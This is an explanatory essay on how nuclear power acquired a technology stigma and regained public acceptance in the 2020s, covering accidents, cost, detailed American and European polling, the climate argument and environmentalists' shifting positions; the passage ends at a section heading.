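# How nuclear power regained acceptance in the 2020s, and what reverses a technology stigma

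## What a technology stigma is, and how nuclear power acquired one

Nuclear power is electricity made with the heat that atoms release when they split. Commercial reactors date from the late 1950s, and for about twenty years most Americans approved of them. Support then fell in the United States and many other countries. Western countries built few new reactors, and some governments chose a phase-out, a law or policy to close existing reactors and build no more. In the 2020s, public opinion, laws and some very large private buyers of electricity shifted back in nuclear power's favour. Researchers who study how the public judges danger describe nuclear power in the decades between as having a technology stigma.

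### What a reactor does

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine that drives a generator. Manufacturers press the uranium fuel into pellets and stack them in metal rods. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons to keep this chain reaction steady.

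A coal plant works much like a nuclear plant once the steam is made. Coal and gas plants get their heat by burning carbon-based fuel, which produces carbon dioxide, while a reactor burns nothing. Nuclear power still causes some emissions, from mining and refining uranium and from making the plant's steel and cement.

After a few years the fuel no longer sustains the reaction well, and operators take it out. This spent fuel is solid, intensely radioactive, and gives off so much heat that it has to sit under water for years before operators can move it into dry casks of steel and concrete. The usual long-term plan is to put it in a repository deep underground. The US government proposed one for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It would have to contain its waste for twice as long as recorded human history, according to Slovic, Layman and colleagues in their study of what the project might do to the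 state's economy, *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*. Where no such repository exists, the US National Academies point out, a town that accepts a new reactor may also end up keeping its spent fuel for a long time.

### Defining the stigma

In ancient Greece, a stigma was a bodily mark that showed its bearer was, for example, a slave or a criminal. Social scientists later used the word for the disgrace attached to certain people and groups. According to Kunreuther and Slovic's *Coping with Stigma* (1999), Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic extended the term to technologies, places and products in "Technological Stigma", a 1995 article in *American Scientist*. In the article, a technology is stigmatized when the public identifies it as dangerous because of its associated health risks and avoids it.

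Taken alone, this is too broad, because it would include asbestos, which people avoid for good reason. People live with many hazardous things. According to *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), a chapter in a volume edited by Rajeev Gowda and Jeffrey Fox, they shun a stigmatised thing "not just because it is dangerous" but also because something that was good, or should have been, now seems tainted. A technology stigma is therefore a mark of danger or taint that leads people to shun a technology more than its measured risks and costs explain.

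Some avoidance is correct. Kunreuther and Slovic give the example of a restaurant with lax hygiene, which deserves its bad name. They also show that it can be hard to tell at the time whether avoidance is justified. In late 1995 British beef consumption fell by 20 percent amid reports linking a cattle disease to a fatal brain disease in humans. Four years later, Kunreuther and Slovic could not yet say whether the boycott had been a public health success that prevented an epidemic or a destructive panic over harmless beef.

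At least one experiment has separated the effect of nuclear power's stigma from the effect of its risk. *Nuclear Cognition*, De Kirby and Nordhaus's review of half a century of research on American attitudes, describes how Abdulla and colleagues asked people to choose their ideal mix of energy sources for cutting carbon emissions. Both groups saw the same calculated risk for each source, but only one group saw the sources' names. That group put 40 percent less nuclear power in its mix.

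That evidence is about as clean as any on this question, but a person who reads "nuclear" may also stop believing the figure, sometimes with good reason. Slovic, Layman and colleagues cite the link between reactors and the spread of nuclear weapons, and a record of mismanagement that includes releases of radioactive material from American military sites. Experts of the time were less sympathetic, and one physicist they quote called the public "insane" on the subject and meant it literally. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, report that some critics object to research in this field because it treats the experts' estimate as the true one and everybody else's as a distortion of it. This objection is stronger where experts have little experience to go on, as with a waste store that must last for millennia, than for operating reactors, which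 have run for decades and left records of accidents and deaths that anyone can compare with those of coal.

A taboo is stricter than a stigma. It is a shared rule that nobody should even consider an act, whatever its benefits in a given case. The norm against using nuclear weapons is the standard example. Kunreuther and Slovic ask what probability of a core-damaging accident is tolerable, given what it costs to make a reactor safer. People can debate that question about a stigmatised technology, but under a taboo even asking it is an offence. Nuclear power in the United States had a stigma, because Americans kept running their reactors through the worst years and pollsters kept finding large minorities or more in favour. A ban on building superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks) would be a taboo only if people refused to weigh the benefits at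 all, and comparisons with nuclear power should take that difference into account.

### A utility and a town

If an American utility drops a planned reactor because a gas plant would make cheaper electricity, that is not stigma under the definition above. The company compared two prices, and would presumably compare them again if gas became expensive. If it would also have dropped a non-nuclear plant with the same cost, delays and output, then its decision did not depend on the reactor being nuclear.

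The price of nuclear power may already reflect other people's fear, so even a utility that isn't worried about radiation can end up paying for it. The National Academies observe that winning over or defeating local opposition costs money, often when a project is especially vulnerable, and that a technology's reputation for controversy can spread through financial markets. Kunreuther and Slovic make a similar point about accidents. If another reactor had a contained accident like the one at Three Mile Island, they argue, the largest costs might come from the public reaction, perhaps even a shutdown of the whole industry, and could reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Knowing that a utility acted on cost therefore doesn't tell us how much of that cost came from stigma.

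Now take a town that happily uses nuclear electricity but refuses to host a waste store. It could be guilty of nothing more than not wanting a large industrial site next door, as it would not want a landfill. It could also be stigmatising waste while having no quarrel with reactors, and people do seem to separate the two. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, cite a survey of people who attend conventions. About 3 percent said they would stay away from a host city within 100 miles of a reactor, and 23 percent said they would avoid one near a repository for high-level waste. European polls run the same way. In France, Germany and Britain between 60 and 70 percent of respondents in 2022 thought an underground waste site dangerous for the people living near it, yet more of them chose nuclear power than the year before, according to Brugidou and Bouillet (2023), in *A return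 to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion*. (Both authors do research for EDF, the utility that runs France's reactors.)

A third possibility is that the townspeople are not afraid themselves but expect visitors and buyers to be. That expectation can be reasonable. In 1987 two scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, sawed open an abandoned cancer therapy machine, and the radioactive caesium inside contaminated several hundred people and killed four. Hotels elsewhere turned away Goiânia's residents. Slovic, Layman and colleagues report that prices for clothing and other goods made in the city fell by 40 percent and stayed low for a month or more, though nobody ever showed that any of those goods were contaminated.

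It is uncertain how much of this would happen near a well-run repository. When the same research group asked a national sample about a repository 100 miles away, 41 percent said it would make a place less desirable for a convention, and 73 percent said the same about raising a family. But the researchers distrusted such answers because people are poor at predicting what they will do. Metz, a critic, went further, pointing out that people live much closer to nuclear sites than they say they would like to, and that the Las Vegas economy showed no damage from the Yucca Mountain plan. Slovic and colleagues replied that the repository did not yet exist, and that 80 percent of the population of the contiguous United States lived within 100 miles of an operating reactor, which left few places to move to. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the loss would be. The State of Nevada,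 whose government opposed the repository, had also sponsored much of the research.

Kunreuther and Slovic suggest offering insurance, guaranteed property values and compensation to places that host unpopular facilities. A town worried about its neighbours' prejudices should be open to such an offer. If it turns down full compensation for a waste store no riskier than the refinery it already has, its own residents stigmatise the store.

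### From majority support to phase-outs

In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) trace the frightening images of nuclear energy to the discovery of radioactivity shortly before 1900, decades before the first reactor. Nuclear weapons then gave those images a basis in fact, and careless handling of military waste made people distrust those in charge. Weart argues in *Images of nuclear energy* that nuclear energy gradually became a symbol of industrial and bureaucratic authority, and especially of the horrors of modern war.

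Yet reactors remained popular for a generation despite this imagery. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that American surveys before 1977–78 consistently found 70 to 80 percent in favour. The imagery may have contributed to the stigma, but something else had to trigger it.

Accidents are the most obvious possible cause of nuclear power's stigma. In March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material. But when the governor suggested that pregnant women and young children leave, 144,000 people left, 39 percent of everyone living within 15 miles. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. In some American surveys over the following years, support for nuclear power was below 40 percent.

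An accident's death toll does not predict this kind of reaction very well. Slovic, Layman and colleagues observe that a train crash can kill many people without wider consequences, because everyone understands trains. When a small accident happens in a system that seems poorly understood, people take it as a warning of something worse and hold it against every similar plant in the world. Nuclear power was unusually vulnerable to this. In studies where people rated dozens of hazards, it ranked high on two clusters of qualities that psychologists called dread and unknownness. Kasperson and colleagues call the general process the social amplification of risk. News coverage, activists, officials and friends pass on a signal of danger and strengthen it, until the effects reach companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

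If support stayed at its old height until 1977–78 and then began to slip, the decline started before the Three Mile Island accident. Besides accidents, De Kirby and Nordhaus list a growing anti-nuclear movement, falling oil prices and the rising cost of building plants. They also describe a change in vocabulary. During the 1970s, largely because of nuclear power's opponents, people came to sort energy into a small, clean, natural kind, typified by the rooftop solar panel, and a large, dirty, unnatural kind, such as an oil well or a coal plant. Reactors are large and run on mined fuel, so people mostly placed them in the second group even though they emit no smoke.

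American support for nuclear power recovered to about half in the early 1990s and mostly stayed near there, with a high of 60 percent in 2010. But the people polled seldom thought about the subject.

In Europe the consequences were legal as well as psychological. Italy voted to leave nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and construction across Europe almost stopped, with seven new reactors in twenty years. Then in March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, and three cores melted. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities*, a study of the British energy system, reports that a number of countries put nuclear development on hold. Germany, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland all announced phase-outs at one time or another. Brugidou and Bouillet note that the Belgian and German exits, often attributed to Fukushima, had been under discussion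 long before it, the Belgian one in 2003. The accident hastened Germany's exit.

### Fear or cost

It is still unclear whether fear stopped nuclear power. High building costs and cheap gas may have done so instead, and people may have emphasized fear because it was the more interesting explanation.

The case that fear closed reactors is strongest in Europe. Owners don't need a law to make them close reactors that lose money. Germany's last three reactors were still supplying electricity in the winter of 2022–23, when the government postponed their closure by a few months to get through the cold season. They were therefore closed for some reason other than their owners' finances.

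In the United States, there is a stronger case that cost held nuclear power back. In a 2005 comparison of 18 countries, the American public was the second most favourable to nuclear power, after South Korea's, yet American companies had started almost no new plants since the late 1980s. De Kirby and Nordhaus, who want more reactors and write partly to advise their advocates, do not claim that public opposition is the greatest barrier. They point to deregulated electricity markets, unstable and fragmented regulation, cheap natural gas, and the American habit of building each plant as a one-off, while France and South Korea kept costs down. South Korea had both the most favourable public and lower costs, so its reactors do not show which mattered more. De Kirby and Nordhaus also find that perceived benefits predict support for nuclear power better than perceived risks do.

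The two explanations overlap. Delays and financial weakness after Three Mile Island made nuclear power easier for opponents to attack, and stricter rules after an accident make the next plant more expensive. But the explanations predict different outcomes when fear fades. If fear was the main obstacle, friendlier polls and repealed bans should lead to new reactors, allowing for the years it takes to build them. If cost was the main obstacle, a country could accept nuclear power almost completely and still build very little of it.

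## How far public opinion has moved

Americans support nuclear energy much more than they did in 2016 and about as much as they did in 2010. Gallup's polls (2025) found 62 percent in favour in 2010, 44 percent in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025.

### The American polls since 1994

Gallup asks people whether they strongly favour, somewhat favour, somewhat oppose or strongly oppose nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." Interviewers telephone about 1,000 randomly chosen adults, which gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points. In several years Gallup asked only half the sample this question, which raised the margin to about 6 points. It conducted the 1994 poll jointly with the U.S. Council for Energy Awareness, an industry group. The table gives selected years, in percent.

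| Year | In favour | Opposed | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57 | 37 | 17 |
| 2001 | 46 | 48 | 20 |
| 2006 | 56 | 38 | 19 |
| 2010 | 62 | 33 | 16 |
| 2011 | 57 | 38 | 18 |
| 2012 | 57 | 40 | 24 |
| 2016 | 44 | 54 | 30 |
| 2019 | 49 | 49 | 21 |
| 2022 | 51 | 47 | 27 |
| 2023 | 55 | 44 | 22 |
| 2025 | 61 | 35 | 15 |

The figures for 2010 and 2025 are effectively the same. When two polls each have a margin of error of 4 points, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 6 points. The difference between 61 percent in 2025 and 57 percent in early March 2011, days before the Fukushima accident, is also within that range. On this question, then, support in the 2020s returned to its level before Fukushima but did not exceed it. Strong opposition halved between 2016 and 2025, but that only brought it back to its 2009 and 2010 level.

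The slump in between does not fit the timing of the Fukushima accident well. A year after the accident, 57 percent favoured nuclear energy. There was no poll in the months just after it, so a brief drop could have gone unnoticed. The only majority against nuclear energy in the series came in 2016, five years after the accident, and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* connects it with low fuel prices. Support has since recovered, but it remains well below the 70 to 80 percent that surveys found before 1977–78. Those surveys used different questions, however.

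A second series, from Pew Research Center, covers the slightly different question of whether people want more nuclear plants. Support rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in spring 2025, according to *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). The 2025 survey covered 5,085 adults from a standing panel that the Center recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Nuclear News' *Pew shows majority support for U.S. nuclear* (2024) gives the readings in between: 50 percent in 2021, 54 in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. About two-thirds of the rise had happened by 2022. The rise is smaller when measured from 2019, for which De Kirby and Nordhaus report a Pew figure of 49 percent. From that year it is 10 points instead of 16.

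Answers to other poll questions also show support for expansion. Gallup (2026) asked whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on each of six energy sources. For nuclear power, 46 percent wanted more, up from 32 percent in 2019, and 25 percent wanted less. More people wanted greater emphasis on solar (66 percent) and wind (55 percent), but both shares had fallen since 2021, and nuclear power was the only one of the six to gain.

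Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports 46 percent as the highest figure to date, but Gallup has asked the question only since 2013. Pew's series on building more plants starts in 2016. Neither covers 2010, when support for using nuclear energy peaked, so Americans may have been just as keen to build reactors then.

### A plant in one's own area

Gallup asked Americans five times between 2001 and 2007 whether they would favour a nuclear plant in their area, and did not ask again until March 2026. Between 2007 and 2026, strong opposition fell from 44 to 34 percent, total opposition fell from 59 to 53 percent, and support rose from 40 to 45 percent.

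This change is smaller than it looks. Strong opposition was also 37 percent in 2004 and 2006, and a drop from 37 to 34 percent is within the margin of error. The record also has a nineteen-year gap, so it is impossible to tell whether opposition softened in the 2020s or long before.

The gap between support for nuclear energy and support for a local plant has not closed. In 2006, 56 percent favoured using nuclear energy and 42 percent favoured a local plant, a difference of 14 points. The latest figures are 61 percent (in 2025) and 45 percent (in 2026), a difference of 16. Gallup found that only 71 percent of people who want more emphasis on nuclear energy would favour a plant in their own area. Nobody asked the rest whether they would accept a gas plant or a refinery there, so these answers can't show how much of their reluctance is stigma.

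Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, argues that the phrase "your area" in a poll question exaggerates the resistance, because someone living in the middle of a city might not want a major industrial facility of any kind there. Her firm, which has published polls on nuclear energy going back to 1983, instead asked about adding a small modular reactor (up to about 300 megawatts and designed to be largely built in a factory) next to the nuclear plant nearest to the respondent's home. Seventy percent of respondents found that acceptable.

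But the Pew Research Center counts only six reactors in the western United States, so many people who said yes were agreeing to a reactor far from their own homes. Only 24 percent had heard of small modular reactors.

Her evidence from people who live within ten miles of a reactor is more convincing. In 2022, 78 percent of them said that another reactor there would be acceptable. They may earn their living from the plant or have got used to it, and opponents may have moved away or never moved in. A company that adds a reactor to an existing site should therefore expect less opposition than one that needs a new site.

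### Why polls differ by ten points or more

Bisconti finds more support for nuclear power than other pollsters do. The *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72 percent support, and her 2026 survey found 77 percent, equal to the record she had found in 2024. Her firm did many of its earlier surveys for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body, and she names no sponsor for the latest one.

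Polls by the market research firm Savanta for Radiant Energy Group, an energy consultancy, are at the low end. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), Savanta found 40 percent in favour across 23 states in 2024, the same year Bisconti found 77 percent. Radiant Energy Group's *Public Attitudes toward Clean Energy* (2023) gave an earlier national figure of 46 percent.

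| Poll of Americans | Question | Sample and answers | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti, May–June 2025 | Use of nuclear energy for electricity | Online panel, no "don't know" | 72% |
| Gallup, March 2025 | Almost identical wording | Random telephone sample, "no opinion" recorded | 61% |
| Pew Research Center, April–May 2025 | More nuclear plants | Randomly recruited panel, favour or oppose | 59% |
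| Radiant Energy Group, autumn 2023 | Use of nuclear energy for electricity | "Neither" and "don't know" offered | 46% |

Wording cannot explain the 11-point gap between the first two rows, since the questions are nearly identical. Both polls found 29 percent strongly in favour. But Bisconti found 43 percent somewhat in favour and 6 percent strongly opposed, while Gallup found 32 percent and 15 percent.

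The missing "don't know" option accounts for at most 4 of the 11 points, because about 4 percent of the people in the telephone poll had no opinion and would have had to choose a side in Bisconti's survey. The rest probably comes from the samples. Members of commercial online panels usually sign themselves up, and they may differ from people who answer a telephone poll even when the pollster matches them to the population by age, sex and region. The order of questions could matter as well. Before mentioning nuclear energy, Bisconti's 2025 survey asked people how much they cared about reliable, affordable and clean electricity, which may have reminded them of its advantages. How much each of these contributed is unknown.

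People also answer differently when they are allowed to stay neutral. In the Radiant Energy Group poll, which had a neutral option, 46 percent of Americans supported nuclear energy and 25 percent opposed it. In March of the same year, Gallup offered no neutral option and found 55 percent in favor and 44 percent opposed. Support was 9 points lower with the neutral option, and opposition was 19 points lower. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who oppose nuclear energy when they have to pick a side don't feel strongly about it.

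All four of these questions mention electricity. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that mentioning it reliably raises support, a finding that goes back to the 1970s, and that the industry favours such wording in its own polls. The word may remind people of a benefit, or it may keep them from thinking of nuclear weapons. Support would probably be lower on a question that left the word out than on any of these.

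These polls therefore can't establish a single true level of support. Changes within one pollster's series are better evidence, because the method mostly stays the same, and these series generally show rising support for building plants. Bisconti's question about whether the country should "definitely build" more plants dates from before the 2010 peak. Agreement was 47 percent in 1998 and 71 percent in 2026, and Bisconti describes the high level as new this decade. This is some evidence that support for building has passed its old level, though it comes from the most favourable of the pollsters.

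### How little people think about it

Nuclear power has low salience, meaning that people rarely think about it unless a pollster asks, and their survey answers reflect this. In one survey that de Kirby and Nordhaus describe, nearly 20 percent of the people who said they opposed nuclear energy later said they wanted the country to rely on it more. In another, researchers told people that nuclear plants supply about 20 percent of American electricity and asked what the figure should be. The average answer was 19.9 percent.

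The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes", opinions people make up on the spot when asked. Similar confusion appears abroad. Across the 20 countries in the Radiant Energy Group survey, 54 percent of those who said they tended to oppose nuclear energy wanted their government to keep existing plants running, and 17 percent wanted new ones.

In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 65 percent of Americans chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, and only 14 percent felt very well informed. The share who felt not at all well informed had doubled in a year, from 7 to 15 percent, while support rose 5 points. Bisconti suggests that news about energy made people realise how little they knew. She may be right, but the latest rise in support did not come from people feeling better informed.

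An opinion held this loosely is easy to change. In 2025 Bisconti showed people one graph comparing how much of the time nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants run at full output. Opposition dropped from 28 to 15 percent, and strong support rose from 29 to 44 percent. She takes this as a lesson in how to persuade the public. But she asked again within the same questionnaire, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. A well-chosen graph about building costs might have moved opinion the other way. Eight written messages she tried in 2026 had less effect. People rated them highly, but strong support rose by only 3 points.

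Support has swung in both directions over longer periods. In Gallup's polling it fell by 18 points between 2010 and 2016, then rose by 17 by 2025. Strong opposition, which ought to be the hardest to change, fell from 27 percent to 15 percent in three years. In polling by ecoAmerica (2024), a climate non-profit, support rose from 49 percent in 2018 to 61 percent in 2022, then dropped to 52 percent in 2023 while the Gallup and Pew figures were rising. Sampling error could account for part of that. Gallup warned in *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* that majority opposition could return if fuel prices fell.

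Some stigma seems to remain even among people who like nuclear power. In 2026, 77 percent of Bisconti's respondents favoured it, but only 58 percent believed that most people in their community did. She calls this a perception gap and attributes it to stigma. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them is not very informative. But if three-quarters of Americans are in favour, then so is a majority in nearly every community, and about four in ten people are wrong about their neighbours. The misperception does seem to be shrinking, because a year earlier respondents were about evenly split on whether most of their community was in favour. People who think their neighbours disapprove are likely to keep quiet, which would help a stigma outlast the fear that started it.

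### Men and women, Republicans and Democrats

The widest divide is between men and women. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 74 percent of men and 44 percent of women wanted more nuclear plants, up from roughly 53 and 35 percent in 2018 (de Kirby and Nordhaus). Most of the growth was among men, and the gap widened from about 18 points to 30. Women's support had already reached 44 percent in 2023 (Pew Research Center 2023) and was unchanged in 2025.

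Gallup, by contrast, found that support for using nuclear energy rose more among women than among men. Women's support went from 42 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2025, and men's from 67 to 72 percent. Each group had only about 500 people, so these changes are imprecise. Women may also have become readier to accept existing reactors without wanting more of them. Sixty-seven percent of women still oppose a plant in their own area, compared with 38 percent of men.

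Similar gaps between men and women exist in most countries. Proposed explanations include women's lower trust in the institutions that run nuclear plants and men's greater exposure to science and engineering, but there is little evidence for any of them, according to *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, a poll summary from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body.

Republicans and Democrats in the United States are closer on nuclear power than on any other energy source. In the Pew Research Center survey, 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats favoured more plants, counting people who lean towards each party. That gap was 17 points, compared with 52 for offshore drilling. Support in both parties had grown by about the same amount since 2020.

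Democrats and Republicans don't seem to have moved at the same time. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who want the federal government to encourage nuclear power rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2026, with all of the increase in the first year. Among Republicans, the share rose from 42 to 54 percent. In Gallup polls, Democratic support for using nuclear energy was 46 percent in both 2023 and 2025, while Republican support rose by 12 points, to 74 percent.

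The early Democratic rise came while President Biden was spending money to keep reactors open, which Gallup thinks may have influenced Democrats. The later Republican rise overlapped with Donald Trump's return to office. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that Americans take their view of nuclear power partly from their own side's politicians. If so, support in both parties depends on leaders of both continuing to approve. Support has not yet passed its 2009 highs of 76 percent among Republicans and 54 percent among Democrats.

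### Outside the United States

In autumn 2024, interviewers for the Eurobarometer, a series of surveys funded by European Union institutions, asked 26,510 people in person whether nuclear energy would have a positive, negative or no effect on their way of life over the next 20 years. In the EU as a whole, 56 percent expected a positive effect and 35 percent a negative one. According to the World Nuclear Association, the positive share was higher than in 2021 in 24 of the 35 countries surveyed. Some of that increase came during the energy shock of 2021–22. The question is vague, however, and someone can expect nuclear energy to have a positive effect without wanting a new reactor.

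In a survey that the consultancy Radiant Energy Group commissioned and analysed, 20,122 people in 20 countries were asked more directly whether they supported using nuclear energy in their own country. On average, 46 percent supported it and 28 percent opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every country except Spain, Brazil and Japan. In Britain the figures were 43 and 29 percent, and in Germany, which had closed its last reactors that spring, 42 and 29. Support was highest in China and Russia, at 61 percent, but comparing levels between countries is risky. The consultancy notes that Chinese respondents are less inclined to answer "don't know".

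More people in Ireland oppose building nuclear power plants there than support it. In a December 2025 Red C survey of 1,000 adults for the consulting firm KPMG, one in three backed building them, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and about 45 percent were opposed, according to The Irish Times' *One in three Irish adults backs building nuclear power plants*. With samples of that size, the rise is only slightly larger than chance could produce. Ireland's lack of reactors does not by itself explain the result, because Norway has none either, and 46 percent of people there told the Radiant Energy Group survey that they supported nuclear energy, against 27 percent who opposed it.

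## The climate argument and the environmentalists who changed sides

One explanation for nuclear power's recovery is that global warming gave people a reason to reconsider reactors. People who make this argument say that warming is a greater danger than nuclear power, and that wind and solar power can't replace fossil fuels quickly or reliably enough on their own. They add that reactors emit very little greenhouse gas and kill far fewer people per unit of electricity than fossil fuels do. They conclude that anyone who wants to limit warming should accept reactors, even if they don't like them. Researchers call this way of presenting nuclear power "climate framing."

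### How good the argument is

It is hard to say whether warming is a greater danger than nuclear power, because the two risks have no common scale. A death rate can include reactor accidents but not the chance that a reactor programme helps a country build a bomb, and a nuclear war could be worse than several degrees of warming. A defender of the climate argument could reply that China, the United States, India and Russia emit more than half of the world's carbon dioxide and already have nuclear weapons, so more reactors there would not add a nuclear-armed state. That reply is weaker for a country building its first reactor.

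The figures on deaths and emissions are firmer. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. It also lists median emissions estimates published in 2014 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. These estimates cover a plant's whole life, including mining and construction.

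| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Greenhouse gas, thousand tonnes per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.62 | 820 |
| Gas | 2.82 | 490 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 24 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 11 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 12 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 48 |

By these figures, coal kills about 800 times as many people as nuclear power for the same electricity and emits nearly 70 times as much greenhouse gas. The emissions ratio depends on the method. A UN assessment in 2022 put nuclear power's emissions at about half the figure in the table, and in 2020 Our World in Data put coal's emissions at hundreds of times those of nuclear, solar and wind power. The figure for coal deaths is probably too low, because it comes from European plants with good pollution controls. The differences in death rates between wind, nuclear and solar power are too small to matter.

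Critics dispute how many people the Chernobyl accident killed. Canary Media's *Chart* ranks nuclear power as the second-safest energy source even with the Chernobyl and Fukushima deaths included, but the count leaves out most of the cancers that low doses of radiation may cause over decades. The World Health Organization projected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the people most exposed to Chernobyl's fallout. In 2006, Greenpeace put the total at about 93,000.

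Even if Greenpeace's death toll is right, nuclear power is much safer than fossil fuels. The world's reactors had generated nearly 100,000 terawatt-hours by the early 2020s, so the toll works out at about one death per terawatt-hour. That is some thirty times the rate in the table, but only about a third of the rate for gas and a twenty-fifth of the rate for coal.

But death rates leave out other kinds of harm. More than 150,000 people left their homes around Fukushima, and some towns stayed empty for years. Someone who cares deeply about such losses can accept every number in the table and still prefer wind power.

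The claim about renewables is the most contested. De Kirby and Nordhaus write that many academic and government studies find that any plausible route to very low emissions includes existing reactors and a substantial number of new ones. "Any" is too strong, because in 2015 Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer, and his colleagues published a plan to run the United States entirely on wind, water and sunlight. Twenty-one researchers criticised its modelling two years later, but solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then, which strengthens Jacobson's case.

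New reactors can also be very slow to build. France began its newest one, at Flamanville, in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024. Advocates answer that France built most of its other reactors within about fifteen years, so the slowness isn't inherent. Reactors also don't always run when people need them. Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026), in *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*, note that drought impaired the cooling of French reactors in 2022.

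The climate argument is much stronger for keeping a working reactor than for building a new one. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that closing nuclear plants has reliably led to higher carbon dioxide emissions. Whether a new plant is worth having depends on what else the same money could build, and how soon.

### Environmentalists who changed their minds

Stewart Brand, who created the American counterculture handbook *Whole Earth Catalog*, argued in his 2009 book *Whole Earth Discipline* that environmentalists should embrace nuclear power because of climate change. That year Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace in Britain, said publicly that he had been wrong to oppose nuclear power. The British columnist George Monbiot came to support it in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident. He argued that an earthquake and a tsunami had hit an old plant with poor safety features, but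 as far as anyone knew the radiation had not yet killed anybody.

In November 2013 the climate scientists James Hansen, Ken Caldeira, Kerry Emanuel and Tom Wigley published an open letter to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power. They wrote that renewable sources would not grow fast enough to supply cheap and reliable power at the scale required, and they asked environmental groups to support safer reactors. The four had not been anti-nuclear campaigners themselves, but their letter mattered because environmentalists already trusted them on warming, especially Hansen, whose 1988 testimony to the US Senate had made the subject front-page news.

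In 2015 Brand and seventeen others published *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which argued that people spare nature by living in cities, farming intensively and using concentrated sources of energy such as nuclear power. This went further than the climate argument because it rejected the old environmentalist ideal of small-scale living in harmony with nature. Ted Nordhaus co-wrote both the manifesto and *Nuclear Cognition*, so he has a stake in whether environmentalists can be won over.

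In 2016, two employees of California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, Kristin Zaitz and Heather Hoff, founded a group called Mothers for Nuclear while the plant faced closure. They spoke as environmentalists and as parents. Women have long been less favourable to nuclear power than men, so it made sense for mothers to make the case, but opponents could easily reply that the founders worked at a nuclear plant.

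The Finnish Green party is the clearest case of an organisation changing sides. It left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 because the government had backed new reactors. At its conference in May 2022, members voted to treat nuclear power as sustainable energy, and to support longer lives for existing reactors and easier licensing for small ones.

Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, changed her position much less. In October 2022 she told a German television interviewer that closing running reactors would be a mistake if the alternative was coal. She did not call for new ones. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe the attitude of many leading environmentalists to existing plants as "grudging acceptance", which fits her remark.

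### Environmentalists who did not

The German Greens grew out of local campaigns against reactors and waste sites in the 1970s. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, two ministries led by Greens advised against extending the lives of Germany's last three reactors. They argued that new fuel would not arrive until the autumn of 2023, that the last full safety reviews dated from 2009, and that reactors could replace little of the missing gas, since Germany used most of its gas for heating and industry. The party also pointed out that Germany had no permanent store for its nuclear waste. It later accepted a delay of a few months in closing the reactors.

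In 2022 Leonore Gewessler, a Green who was then Austria's climate minister, took the European Union to court over its taxonomy, a list of investments that count as sustainable, after the European Commission added nuclear power to it under certain conditions. *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* (2023), a study of how to raise support there, describes the label as a framing strategy that places reactors beside renewables in people's minds. Austria objected to this grouping, arguing that an activity that can cause a severe accident and leaves waste for many thousands of years does significant harm to the environment and so could not qualify. Greenpeace brought its own case in 2023. The EU's General Court dismissed Austria's case in September 2025.

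Greenpeace argues mainly that a euro spent on wind or solar power cuts emissions sooner, and by more, than a euro spent on a reactor, so nuclear power slows the response to warming. It also cites the risks of accidents, waste and weapons and, since Russian troops occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022, the danger of reactors in a war.

Cost and construction time are good arguments against many new reactors, but not against reactors that were paid for decades ago. A group with no other objection would have wanted the German plants to stay open. Waste doesn't justify closing them either, since Germany must store the waste it already has and a few more years would add little. The remaining objection is the fear of an accident. A German Green could fairly say that the country is densely populated and that an accident, though very unlikely, might empty a region for decades. How much weight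 to give that is partly a matter of values. But burning coal instead almost certainly kills people every year, and someone who accepts those deaths while refusing a much smaller expected number from reactors is treating nuclear power as tainted.

### The reasons people give, and the reasons that predict

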